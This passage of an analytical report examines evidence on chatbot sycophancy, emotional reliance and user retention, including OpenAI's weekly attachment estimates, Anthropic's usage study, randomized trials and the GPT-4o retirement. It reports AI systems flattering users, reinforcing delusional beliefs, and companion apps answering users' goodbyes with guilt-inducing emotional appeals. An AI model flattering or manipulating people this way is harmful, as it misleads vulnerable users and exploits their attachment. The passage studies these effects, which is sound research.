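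The trial also gives a small clue about retention. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, reported that very few users kept talking to Sam after the study, although it had validated them every day. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details. So validation wasn't enough to keep people who had other students around them, as the fourth view would predict. But the human pairs had first met briefly in person, and because most participants were not very lonely, the trial can't show how isolated people would react. Elizabeth Dunn, its senior author, thought chatbots might be more valuable to isolated people such as some elderly adults, but in Pew's survey the oldest adults were the least likely to use chatbots for support.

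Making a chatbot seek closeness doesn't seem to help much either. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people felt slightly more positive in the moment with a relationship-seeking model than with a relationship-avoiding one, but the benefit faded with repeated use. After a month, relationship-seeking made no measurable difference to emotional or social health. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations, so a useful benefit is unlikely.

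Advice can influence what people do without making them feel better. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, whose conversations also produced some suggestions. The first group felt slightly worse than the control group right after the chat, and no different at follow-up. Since both groups talked to a chatbot, the trial doesn't show how talking to one compares with having nobody to talk to.

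Luettgau and colleagues also had a language model grade each conversation for sycophancy. The overall grade did not predict whether people followed the advice, which fits the view that flattery is incidental. But in a later, unplanned analysis that split the grade into parts, flattery and validation-seeking did predict whether people followed the advice. The researchers note that a person's motives could both draw flattery from the chatbot and make them more willing to follow its advice.

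This evidence weakens the more hopeful version of the fourth view, in which chatbots fill a gap in care and users stay because they are getting better. It doesn't disprove the view itself, because people often return to things that make them feel better for an evening, even if nothing else changes.

### Which came first

Surveys often find that heavy users of AI are more distressed than other people. This could be because AI use harms them, or because distress leads people to use AI more (reverse causation).

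Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 adults in April and May 2025. They scored depressive symptoms from 0 to 27 on a standard questionnaire, where 10 or more means at least moderate depression. The figures in this table are approximate, derived from the published counts and percentages.

| | Score of 10 or more | Score below 10 |
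|---|---|---|
| Used AI at least daily | 688 | about 1,460 |
| Used AI less often or never | 4,797 | about 13,700 |

Reading across the rows, 32% of daily users had at least moderate symptoms, compared with 26% of everyone else. This looks like evidence that AI use makes people depressed. Reading down the columns, 12.5% of people with such symptoms used AI daily, compared with 9.6% of people without them. Now it looks as though depression makes people use AI. The odds ratio is the same either way:

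(688 × 13,700) / (1,460 × 4,797) ≈ 1.35

Adjusting for age, income and other characteristics lowers it to 1.29, but such adjustments can't show which way any causation runs. Perlis and colleagues wrote that their results are consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms, symptoms prompting AI use, or neither.

Personal use went with more symptoms, while use for work or school did not, which fits both the view that AI use causes symptoms and the view that symptoms lead people to use AI. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher, and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. If AI use caused symptoms, more use would probably cause more of them, but the two estimates are too uncertain to rank. Daily users also tended to be richer and better educated than other people, so heavy use in general isn't a sign that someone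 can't afford help.

*Beyond Frequency*, a study of Chinese university students, found no link between how often they used generative AI and their depressive symptoms. Students who used it for chat or companionship reported slightly more symptoms, but the links with writing assistance and programming were larger, and flattery is an unlikely explanation for those.

A panel study, which questions the same people more than once, can do better. Let D be a person's distress and U their use of chatbots for support, with 1 and 2 marking the first and second survey. Researchers can estimate

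U₂ = a + b·D₁ + c·U₁

D₂ = d + e·U₁ + f·D₁

A positive b means that, among people who used chatbots equally at first, the more distressed used them more later. A positive e means that, among equally distressed people, heavier users became more distressed. If both are positive, distress and use each increase the other. In the newsletter BrainPost, Metko mentions one long-term study in which seeking support from chatbots predicted more loneliness later, which fits a positive e. This does not prove harm, because someone whose marriage is ending may turn to a chatbot first and feel the full loneliness months later. Neither b nor e measures flattery, so a panel study could confirm that distress comes first without showing that flattery is incidental.

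### Need for the first visit, flattery for the stay

Even if need brings people to chatbots, flattery may determine which one they settle on and how long they stay. Vecchione and colleagues take roughly this position. They argue that gaps in care led people to chatbots, and that constant validation and the lack of natural stopping points caused much of the reliance that followed.

Their participants' behaviour is mixed evidence for this view. Many had written instructions telling the chatbot not to flatter them, and one wished it "would fight with me a little bit more", so these people stayed despite the flattery they noticed. But participants also valued not being judged, and a chatbot that never disagrees can easily seem non-judgmental. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, people rated the most accurate chatbot lowest for respect, so some may take disagreement as judgment. If so, when users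 say they want a listener who doesn't judge them, it is hard to tell how much they want agreement.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* gives a rough idea of how much flattery adds. In its three-week trial, people felt only 0.56 points less understood by a neutral chatbot than by the people in their lives, and they felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. With a flattering chatbot, the difference was 0.13 points, so flattery closed most of a fairly small gap. The paper also had people choose blind among three chatbots. All three were equally cheap, patient and available, so the need for a listener can't explain why a majority picked the flattering one. But neither sample consisted of people in distress, and someone with nobody else to talk to might care less about whether a chatbot flatters them.

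Part of the feedback loop could also operate under the fourth view. The first view's worked example requires only that one group return more often than everyone else, for any reason. If the reason is distress, the example still applies, and the group's ratings could push the next version towards flattery. The loop would lack only the step where more flattery widens the gap in retention.

Records of people switching between products could help separate the two accounts. If distressed users mainly need a listener, they should have little preference between chatbots of similar price and quality. If flattery decides which chatbot they stay with, they should move disproportionately to the more agreeable ones, including those users who already had a therapist or close friends.

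A randomized trial would test this more cleanly. Researchers could recruit people on a waiting list for therapy, measure their distress, and randomly give half of them a volunteer to text with every day. Separately, they could randomly assign everyone either a flattering chatbot or an equally warm but candid one, then count how many were still using it a month after the study stopped paying them. If need drives use, having a volunteer should greatly reduce it, and the type of chatbot should hardly matter. If flattery keeps people using chatbots, the flattering one should keep more of them even when they have someone to text. Comparing the most and least distressed participants would show whether flattery has a stronger effect on vulnerable users. An ethics board might well refuse to let researchers give people in distress a chatbot made deliberately more flattering, but an ordinary commercial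 chatbot is probably flattering enough to use instead.

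## How many users are emotionally reliant, and who they are

The worked example of the feedback loop assumed that 5% of a chatbot's users seek validation. That was a guess, and no developer appears to have published a measured figure. This is hard to measure because people can want reassurance without saying so. Developers and psychologists have instead counted related groups, such as people attached to a chatbot, people in a mental health crisis and people who ask for personal advice. Their estimates range from 0.07% to about 15%, largely because some are shares of people and others are shares of conversations.

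### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The most widely quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI defines people as emotionally reliant if they show potential signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to it. It also estimated that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

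ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025). OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the number above 900 million in February, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* repeated that figure in October. OpenAI seems not to have revised its percentages since 2025. The table shows how many people those percentages would represent at three weekly user counts if the rates held, the largest of which, 1.2 billion, is hypothetical.

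| | Share of weekly users | At 800 million | At 900 million | At 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million | 1.8 million |

Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because OpenAI says some users show more than one kind of risk. At 800 million users, the total is between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and about 3 million, if they don't overlap at all.

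The share of users who are ever affected may be higher than the weekly rate. In a stable user base, if the same people stayed attached all year, the yearly share would also be 0.15%. If each attachment lasted four weeks and then someone else's began, about 2% of users would be affected during the year. OpenAI hasn't said which is closer to the truth.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.03% of messages indicate heightened attachment. If attached users wrote as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages would show it. If they wrote ten times as many, only about one in fifty would. The size of the group therefore depends a lot on how many such messages a user must send to count as attached, which OpenAI didn't specify.

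The estimates cover a single point in time, after OpenAI had updated its default model, by then GPT-5, partly to discourage reliance. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for April 2025, when HH, the withdrawn version of GPT-4o, was public. So the 0.15% figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT had more attached users when it was more flattering.

### Why counts of rare events are fragile

If 0.1% of users are attached, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will overstate the rate. Among a million users, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 who are attached and 999 of the 999,000 who are not. Only 47% of the 1,899 flagged users would be real cases, and the estimated rate would be 0.19% instead of 0.1%. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, and says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful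 share of the real cases.

More generally, let t be the true rate, d the fraction of real cases that the classifier detects, and f the fraction of everyone else that it flags by mistake. The reported rate is d·t + f·(1 − t), and solving for t gives

t = (reported rate − f) / (d − f)

OpenAI published neither d nor f for its user counts. These are the true rates that could lie behind a reported 0.15%:

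| | No false alarms | 0.05% false alarms | 0.1% false alarms | 0.15% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier detects 90% | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0 |
| Classifier detects 30% | 0.50% | 0.33% | 0.17% | 0 |

A false-alarm rate of 0.15% would be impressive for software that interprets people's feelings from their messages, yet false alarms at that rate could produce the whole figure without a single real case. Missed cases would make the figure too low. In a later post on recognising context in sensitive conversations, OpenAI wrote that signals of risk can be subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary chats, so the software could plausibly detect well below 90% of cases. At 800 million users, the estimates in the table range from zero to 4 million people. Real conversations about attachment clearly exist, so the left-hand and middle columns are more believable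 than the last one, but nobody outside OpenAI can narrow the range much.

Heavy users are also more likely to be flagged by mistake. If each conversation has a 0.01% chance of triggering a false alarm, a person with three conversations a week has a 0.03% chance of being falsely flagged that week, and a person with 50 has a 0.5% chance. Even if no user were attached, the flagged group would consist mostly of heavy users. Any finding that reliance goes with heavy use should be checked for this effect.

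### Conversations about personal matters

Companies can count conversations more easily than people, because the categories are broader and less rare. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations from Claude's free and Pro accounts over two weeks in April 2025. It excluded requests for written content, such as stories and blog posts, and used a model to sort the rest. It classed 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the 4.5 million, as affective, meaning personal exchanges in which someone wanted relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%.

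These figures have a milder form of the same measurement problem. Three people labelled 100 conversations by hand, and Claude agreed with them on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. If Claude wrongly labelled 1% of ordinary conversations as affective, about a third of the 2.9% would be mistakes. The category also excludes people who ask medical questions out of fear, because the researchers treated those as requests for information.

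The 2.9% is a share of conversations, not users. If everyone has ten conversations a month and is equally likely to have an affective one, about a quarter of users would have at least one that month. If a few people account for most affective conversations, the share of users could be below 3%. The sample can't show which is closer to the truth. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), it contained an average of at most 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category, so a few people didn't dominate the results, but a person with 100 such chats would look much like a person with one.

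Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when someone wanted dangerous weight-loss advice. Users' language typically became slightly more positive by the end. This measures only how people expressed themselves within a single chat, and someone might also sound happier because Claude had just confirmed a mistaken belief. Anthropic deliberately left out delusions and extreme patterns of use, so the study has little bearing on the people at greatest risk.

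ChatGPT's users seem to ask for advice more often than Claude's. About 15% of ChatGPT conversations are requests for life advice, nearly half of them about other people, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to the New York Times, as described in Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). Personal guidance made up about 6% of Anthropic's 2026 sample. OpenAI hasn't published the document, so it's hard to tell whether its users differ from Claude's or whether "life advice" is a wider category. It probably includes asking how to word an apology to a sister, which involves no emotional reliance.

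Claude's users may also have changed since 2025, when Anthropic described most of their conversations as work. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), personal use made up about 35% of chats on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people asked more often for emotional support, medical information and investment advice. Most of this personal use isn't affective by the 2025 definition, but the 2.9% figure is old enough that it may understate current affective use.

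### A small group of heavy users

The best evidence on how emotional use varies between people comes from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Phang, Lampe and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers, each of which uses a language model to detect one cue in a conversation, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. They then tracked people who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken conversation feature, on at least one day in late 2024.

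About 6,000 of these people spoke mostly English. On most classifiers, the majority of them triggered a cue never or in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cues appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. So even among the heaviest voice users, emotional use was mostly limited to a minority.

This isn't an estimate of how common reliance is, because the 6,000 were an extreme group in a product that then had more than 400 million weekly users, and people use voice and text differently. Phang and colleagues also ranked users separately for each cue, so the 10% who most often sought support may not be the same people as the 10% whom ChatGPT most often called by a pet name.

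The heavy users triggered every cue more often than a random sample of people who used the voice mode, and some cues more than twice as often. But in a survey with 4,076 responses, the two groups gave broadly similar answers. Heavy users were only slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, and only a minority of either group did. The survey probably missed some of the most attached users, because answering was optional and it appeared only on the website, while the voice mode had at first been available only on phones.

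Over three months, emotional cues held steady or declined for most of the heavy users and rose for a small number. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those people's lives caused the rise.

In a randomized trial, the researchers asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, in text or in one of two voice personalities. Most of the 981 who finished did about the minimum, while a few used it far more. Time spent predicted emotional engagement better than any other factor the researchers found, and the heaviest users ended the trial more dependent and with less social contact than when they began. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and people chose how much extra time to spend, so heavy use could be a cause of these changes or a result of them.

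This concentration matters more to the feedback loop than the number of reliant users, because a small group that talks to a chatbot for hours could supply a much larger share of the ratings than its share of users.

### Age, sex, loneliness and diagnosis

OpenAI's records were little help in describing emotionally reliant users. Phang and colleagues noted that ChatGPT didn't collect many of the facts they wanted to control for, such as gender. Most descriptions therefore come from surveys of people who ask chatbots for support, a much larger group than those who depend on them.

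The clearest pattern is by age, as the gap between young and old adults in Pew's survey suggested. The most recent survey by McBain and colleagues implies that about 8 million young Americans have asked a chatbot for help when distressed, according to Science News' *More young people are looking to AI chatbots for mental health help*. That is several times OpenAI's worldwide count of attached weekly users, though it covers only young people in one country. Most of the 8 million must therefore have asked for help without becoming reliant, at least in the sense OpenAI measures.

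Very heavy use seems to be rare among teenagers too. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) covers OpenAI's first report on teenage use, in which average use was short and less than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without stopping. Some of these heavy users were presumably doing homework, and session length is a poor measure of attachment.

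There is much less evidence on whether men or women are more likely to become attached to chatbots on their own. Phang and colleagues' trial had almost equal numbers of each, but that reflects how the researchers recruited participants.

Loneliness is only a weak predictor of emotional reliance. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations. People with less social contact also spent longer with the chatbot, but social contact accounted for less than 1% of the variation in time spent (a correlation of −0.09). In Anthropic's study, people who sought companionship from Claude often described persistent loneliness, existential dread or difficulty in forming connections. Many attached users are probably lonely, but selecting users by loneliness alone would mostly find people who are not attached.

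Diagnosis is hardest to study because the most unwell people are the least likely to answer a survey. Perlis and colleagues found a link between depressive symptoms and daily AI use, but they relied on a questionnaire score, not a diagnosis, and included every kind of use. Their finding can't show how many attached users have a psychotic illness, which is the most important number for judging the risk of delusions.

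Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, quotes the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, who calls the slide from ordinary tasks into personal subjects "relational drift". Most of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed described the same thing, and Anthropic saw some long coaching or counselling conversations turn into companionship. If this is how people usually become reliant, then who becomes reliant depends mainly on who uses chatbots for ordinary tasks.

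### Whether companion apps attract different people

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer affection from the start, so they are the obvious place to check whether chatbots attract vulnerable users. People certainly use them differently from Claude. Replika exists to provide a friend, while companionship and roleplay were a tiny part of what people did with Claude, which Anthropic trains to discourage romantic roleplay. It is harder to establish whether the apps' users were already different before they joined. In the study of Character.AI users described earlier, those who shared their logs were more often single than those who refused, so any survey of volunteers from these apps could easily exaggerate how attached and solitary the average user is.

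Even a perfect survey of current users can't separate the people an app attracts from the people it keeps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a companion app's users are lonely, compared with 15% of a general assistant's. The companion app may attract twice the share of lonely people. Or both may attract 15%, and the companion app's share may eventually rise to 30% because its other users leave about 2.4 times as often as its lonely ones. The app could also have made some users lonelier. A survey of people in their first week, before they have had time to leave or change, would show whom the app attracts.

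That comparison still wouldn't isolate the effect of flattery, because companion apps also advertise companionship, and some offer erotic conversation. A lonely person might choose one even if its characters were blunt. The best comparison would be between two companion apps with the same features and prices, one of them known for disagreeing with its users.

Phang and colleagues came closer to testing for self-selection by comparing ChatGPT users who chose voice with trial participants randomly assigned to it. In 398,707 conversations from October and November 2024, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice as in text. In the trial, they found no clear evidence that voice users showed more of these cues. They concluded that people who want emotional contact choose voice, though this is self-selection within a single product, where everyone could have typed instead.

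The conclusion has some weak points. Two-thirds of the trial's participants had set topics each day, which may have suppressed emotional conversations they would otherwise have started. Nearly 70% of participants had never used voice mode before. People may also have chosen voice for reasons unrelated to flattery, such as because a spoken reply feels more human or because they were driving.

The trial did include something closer to flattery, a voice with an engaging personality, which it compared with a professional, emotionally distant one. The engaging voice showed more emotional cues, but its users didn't clearly show more in return. The heaviest tenth of users had most often been assigned the engaging voice with no set topic, which is slight evidence that warmth lengthens use when people can talk about what they like. The trial couldn't show whether warmth attracts users, because everyone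 in it had agreed to use whatever version they received.

### What psychologists see

Clinicians see some of the people whom surveys miss. The American Psychological Association (APA) questioned licensed American psychologists between 9 and 26 April 2026, and 77% said their patients were using AI, according to Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*. The APA's summary, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, reports that 22% had patients who talked to chatbots for friendship and 13% had patients who did so for intimate relationships. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed that patients felt supported or validated by the chatbots.

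In the survey's most publicized findings, 36% of psychologists reported patients developing some dependency on a chatbot, and 15% reported patients developing distorted thinking or delusions. Both figures appear to cover only psychologists whose patients use chatbots for therapy or companionship. They are shares of psychologists, and the shares of patients affected are probably much smaller. If each psychologist had 30 such patients and noticed every case, 15% of psychologists would have at least one patient with distorted thinking or delusions when only about 0.5% of patients were affected. Likewise, the 36% would correspond to about 1.5% of patients. Caseloads and alertness vary, so these are only illustrations, but they are much closer to OpenAI's numbers than the headline figures are.

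Patients in therapy are more likely than other people to have the conditions in question, so the survey's rates would be too high for the general public. The people clinicians worry about most may also never see one. Only 1,242 of the more than 22,000 psychologists invited responded, and those who had seen a troubling case may have been more likely to do so. In the same survey, 97% thought chatbots might inadvertently reinforce harmful behaviour or delusional beliefs, but a psychologist can think this without having seen a case.

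### How small is "a very small percentage"?

Altman has described the users at risk as a "very small percentage". Hill and Valentino-DeVries's Times investigation cited studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. That figure and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things. Being prone to delusional thinking is a lasting trait that may never cause trouble, while the 0.07% is the share of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a particular week.

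If ChatGPT's users resemble the general population, 40 to 120 million of its 800 million weekly users in October 2025 were prone to delusional thinking. Even if all 560,000 people in OpenAI's estimate came from that group, they would be about 0.5% to 1.4% of it. Altman's phrase is therefore fair for the number of people in visible trouble at any one time, but misleading for the number who might be susceptible. The 560,000 would also include people who would have become ill even without a chatbot. Anthropic later estimated that about 1 in 300 Claude conversations involved severe vulnerability. That rate is higher than any of OpenAI's, but it is again a share of conversations, not of people.

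The feedback loop depends heavily on which of these numbers applies. People in acute crisis, like the attached users considered earlier, are too few to steer a chatbot by their ratings alone. But if people prone to delusional thinking each gave five times as much feedback as everyone else, they would supply between 21% and 47% of the total. They could then influence training, though only if they rate flattery more highly than other users do. People prone to delusional thinking don't necessarily seek validation, and those with paranoid tendencies might even trust a flatterer less.

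## Whether flattery keeps these users longer

OpenAI's weekly counts of attached users can't show retention, because they don't follow the same people over months. A flattering chatbot could end up with a larger share of vulnerable or validation-seeking users in two ways. It could make them more dependent, so they return more often and stay longer than they would with a candid chatbot. Or it could irritate other users into leaving, while these users keep using it as much as before.

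If flattery deepens dependence, a developer who tones it down should help people who already rely on the chatbot. If flattery only drives other people off, toning it down would bring some of them back and shrink the reliant users' share of the ratings, but the reliant users would be no better off.

### Why averages can't separate the two

Suppose a chatbot has 100 heavy users who each spend an hour a day on it and 900 others who each spend ten minutes. The table compares what happens if the heavy users become more dependent with what happens if half of the others leave.

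| | At the start | Heavy users become more dependent | Half of the others leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 100, at 60 minutes | 100, at 101 minutes | 100, at 60 minutes |
| Other users | 900, at 10 minutes | 900, at 10 minutes | 450, at 10 minutes |
| Average per user | 15 minutes | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |

Either way the average rises to 19 minutes, which a company would probably see as a success. If nobody new joined, it would notice that 450 people had left, but in a product growing as fast as ChatGPT, new users can hide a lot of departures.

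Return rates can be misleading too. If half of a chatbot's new users have a 95% chance of coming back each month and the other half have a 50% chance, 73% of the whole group will come back in the first month, and 93% of those who are left will come back in the sixth. The rate rises because most of the casual users have left, even though nobody has grown more attached.

Random assignment solves most of this, as long as the company counts everyone it assigned, including those who quit. If OpenAI did, the higher daily return rate that employees reported for HH means that at least some people came back more than they otherwise would have.

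### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the main results of the 28-day trial that Phang and colleagues also analysed. Participants used GPT-4o in one of nine conditions, which combined text, an engaging voice or a neutral voice with one of three kinds of conversation. The engaging voice was instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating", and the neutral voice to be formal and emotionally restrained. Participants chose their own topics, received a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or received a daily impersonal prompt.

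Participants had to spend five minutes a day with the chatbot and could continue if they wished, so their usage time gives some idea of what held their interest. The 981 people who finished averaged 5.32 minutes a day, ranging from about one minute to nearly 28. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.16 minutes, about 36 seconds more than the 5.56 minutes for the neutral voice. Text users averaged 4.35 minutes, but the gap between voice and text is harder to interpret because the researchers had to estimate how long text users spent. Choosing one's own subject made slightly more difference than the voice's personality. People who did so averaged 6.02 minutes, compared with 5.12 for those given personal prompts and 4.92 for those given impersonal ones.

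The researchers also measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, such as losing sleep over the chatbot. Dependence was low, at 1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week. People with the engaging voice scored about 0.11 points lower on dependence than text users who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, the opposite of what we would expect if an engaging manner made people dependent.

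Even that small advantage is doubtful. The regressions behind it cover 981 people but have about 4,900 degrees of freedom, which suggests that each person was counted five times. That would make small effects look more certain than they are. In a separate model that allowed for repeated surveys of the same person, the three forms of the chatbot did not differ clearly on any of the four outcomes, but heavier use was still linked to dependence, as Phang and colleagues also reported.

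Fang and colleagues tested which starting traits predicted how people ended up, not which ones predicted how long they used the chatbot. People who had already used companion apps ended up more dependent, while those with a strong tendency to attach to others, or to avoid their own emotions, ended up lonelier. The only published clue about who uses chatbots more is the very weak link Phang and colleagues found between heavier use and less social contact. The trial's starting scores for dependence may also reflect the chatbot's effects, because the researchers first measured dependence after people had spent a week with their assigned version. If one version had made people more dependent during that week, the analysis would treat that as a trait they started with.

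None of this tests sycophancy directly. The engaging voice had instructions to reflect the user's emotions, but no version had instructions to agree more or less with the user's opinions. The trial couldn't measure retention either, because participants received $100 for finishing and the researchers excluded anyone who skipped the daily task three days in a row. More than 1,500 of the people who enrolled are missing from the results. Some of them presumably got bored, and the number who got bored with each version would have been better evidence about retention than the minutes of use.

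### Liking and wanting

People can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as some gamblers do. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran a trial to test whether this happens with chatbots that seek a relationship with the user (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). They steered the internal activity of the open-weight model Llama 3.1, much as Cheng, Sieh and colleagues did with other models, to make its answers more or less friendly and personal. The five doses ranged from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (full of humour, professed feelings and interest in the user).

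They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one dose each, for a five-to-ten-minute conversation every weekday over four weeks in 2025. Half discussed emotional and personal subjects, and the other half discussed British politics. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions a month later.

After one conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because people had come to find the friendly versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging. They never found the friendly versions more helpful than the cold ones.

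Wanting moved in the opposite direction. At the end of each week's conversations, people felt on average 6 points sadder about losing a friendly version than a cold one, and the gap widened over time. But much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot for good. People who had used the friendly versions were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers before the trial. Among people who had only one session, friendliness made no clear difference a month later.

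This is probably the best evidence that a chatbot can create demand for its company, as well as attract people who already want it. Self-selection can't explain the result, because nobody chose their version. But the result is about feelings and intentions, and the one measure that took extra time from participants was less clear. At the end, they could either stop or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. On average, this share did not differ significantly between the friendly and cold versions.

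The researchers also found that wanting had risen while liking fell in 23% of people, which they treat as a sign of dependency. But wanting rose in about 68% of all participants and liking fell in about 41%, so 28% would have shown this combination by chance if the two changes were unrelated. The comparison between versions is more useful. The researchers estimated that friendly versions produced one extra case for every 23 users compared with cold versions, and that friendly versions with emotional conversations produced one for every 11 compared with cold versions with political conversations.

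The friendly versions brought no lasting gain in wellbeing to offset this, as the fourth view's evidence showed. People who discussed emotional subjects ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics.

Liking and wanting both peaked at a dose of about 0.5 and were lower at 1. The researchers estimated the typical model released in 2025 at roughly 0.28, so developers could still have increased attachment by making their chatbots friendlier, up to about 0.5.

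The model became more flattering as it became friendlier, so it's impossible to tell which of the two people became attached to. On a standard test, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range than the trial used.

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* varied the chatbot's agreement but not its tone, and people felt better understood by the flattering version as the weeks went on. In the British trial, people felt less understood by the friendly versions. Perhaps people tire of a show of friendship sooner than they tire of agreement, but the trials differed in too many other ways to be sure. The British trial also paid people £12 an hour to come back, so it is weak evidence about retention. Of those who had at least one conversation, 91% finished, with no difference between versions.

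### Answering a goodbye with an appeal

Companion apps have a more direct way of keeping people in a conversation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People did so in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two newer datasets. More than half of the longest chats included a goodbye.

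They then had GPT-4o play the part of a user on six companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. In each of 1,200 conversations, it exchanged four messages with a character and said goodbye. The apps answered 37% of the farewells with an emotional appeal. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some described holding the user back.

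The researchers tested the effect in controlled chats with 3,300 American adults, not in field experiments on the apps' own customers. Emotional appeals increased people's activity after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so a few extra messages can produce a large multiple. They stayed out of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment.

The same appeals made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, especially when the language was needy or coercive. As an invented example, suppose the appeals lengthen the average session from 15 minutes to 17 but raise the share of users who quit each month from 10% to 15%. The average user would stay for 6.7 months instead of 10. A company that measured only session length would see a 13% gain, even though the average user's total time on the app would fall by about a quarter.

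According to De Freitas and colleagues, companion apps tend to have long sessions but lose many users over time. This would be expected if the apps kept a few people using them heavily and lost most of the rest, though people also abandon many other apps quickly. The experiments tested guilt rather than flattery, so they don't show that flattering replies would have the same effects. They do show that a chatbot can lengthen a conversation and make the next one less likely.

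### The people who stayed with GPT-4o

For about six months, some ChatGPT users could choose between a more and a less flattering chatbot in the same app, a choice people rarely get. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating. After protests it brought GPT-4o back, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day.

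The figure seems to show that hardly anyone wanted the more flattering model. But it probably understates the demand, for several reasons:

- Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users paid, to take an invented share, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice.
- Someone who used GPT-4o once a week would appear in only one daily count out of seven, so the share who used it in a given week could have been as high as 0.7%.
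- Subscribers had to select it, and many people never change a default.
- OpenAI says that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so some people who missed its manner may have found enough of it in the newer models.

However, people could have kept using GPT-4o for reasons unrelated to flattery, such as its help with creative writing or a dislike of change.

OpenAI counted a similar share of weekly users, 0.15%, as attached to ChatGPT. These may not be the same people. OpenAI has published nothing that connects the two groups, and the 0.15% is a weekly share while the other figure is daily.

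There is also no published breakdown of the 0.1% by age, loneliness or mental health. The available evidence comes from people who protested, mostly under the hashtag #keep4o. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were "revolting" before the retirement, partly because they found the newer model cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes users who called GPT-4o a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "robotic" and "soulless". The paper interprets the protest as grief at losing an attachment rather than a judgment of the models' quality, but adds that no published study had yet tested the users' claims.

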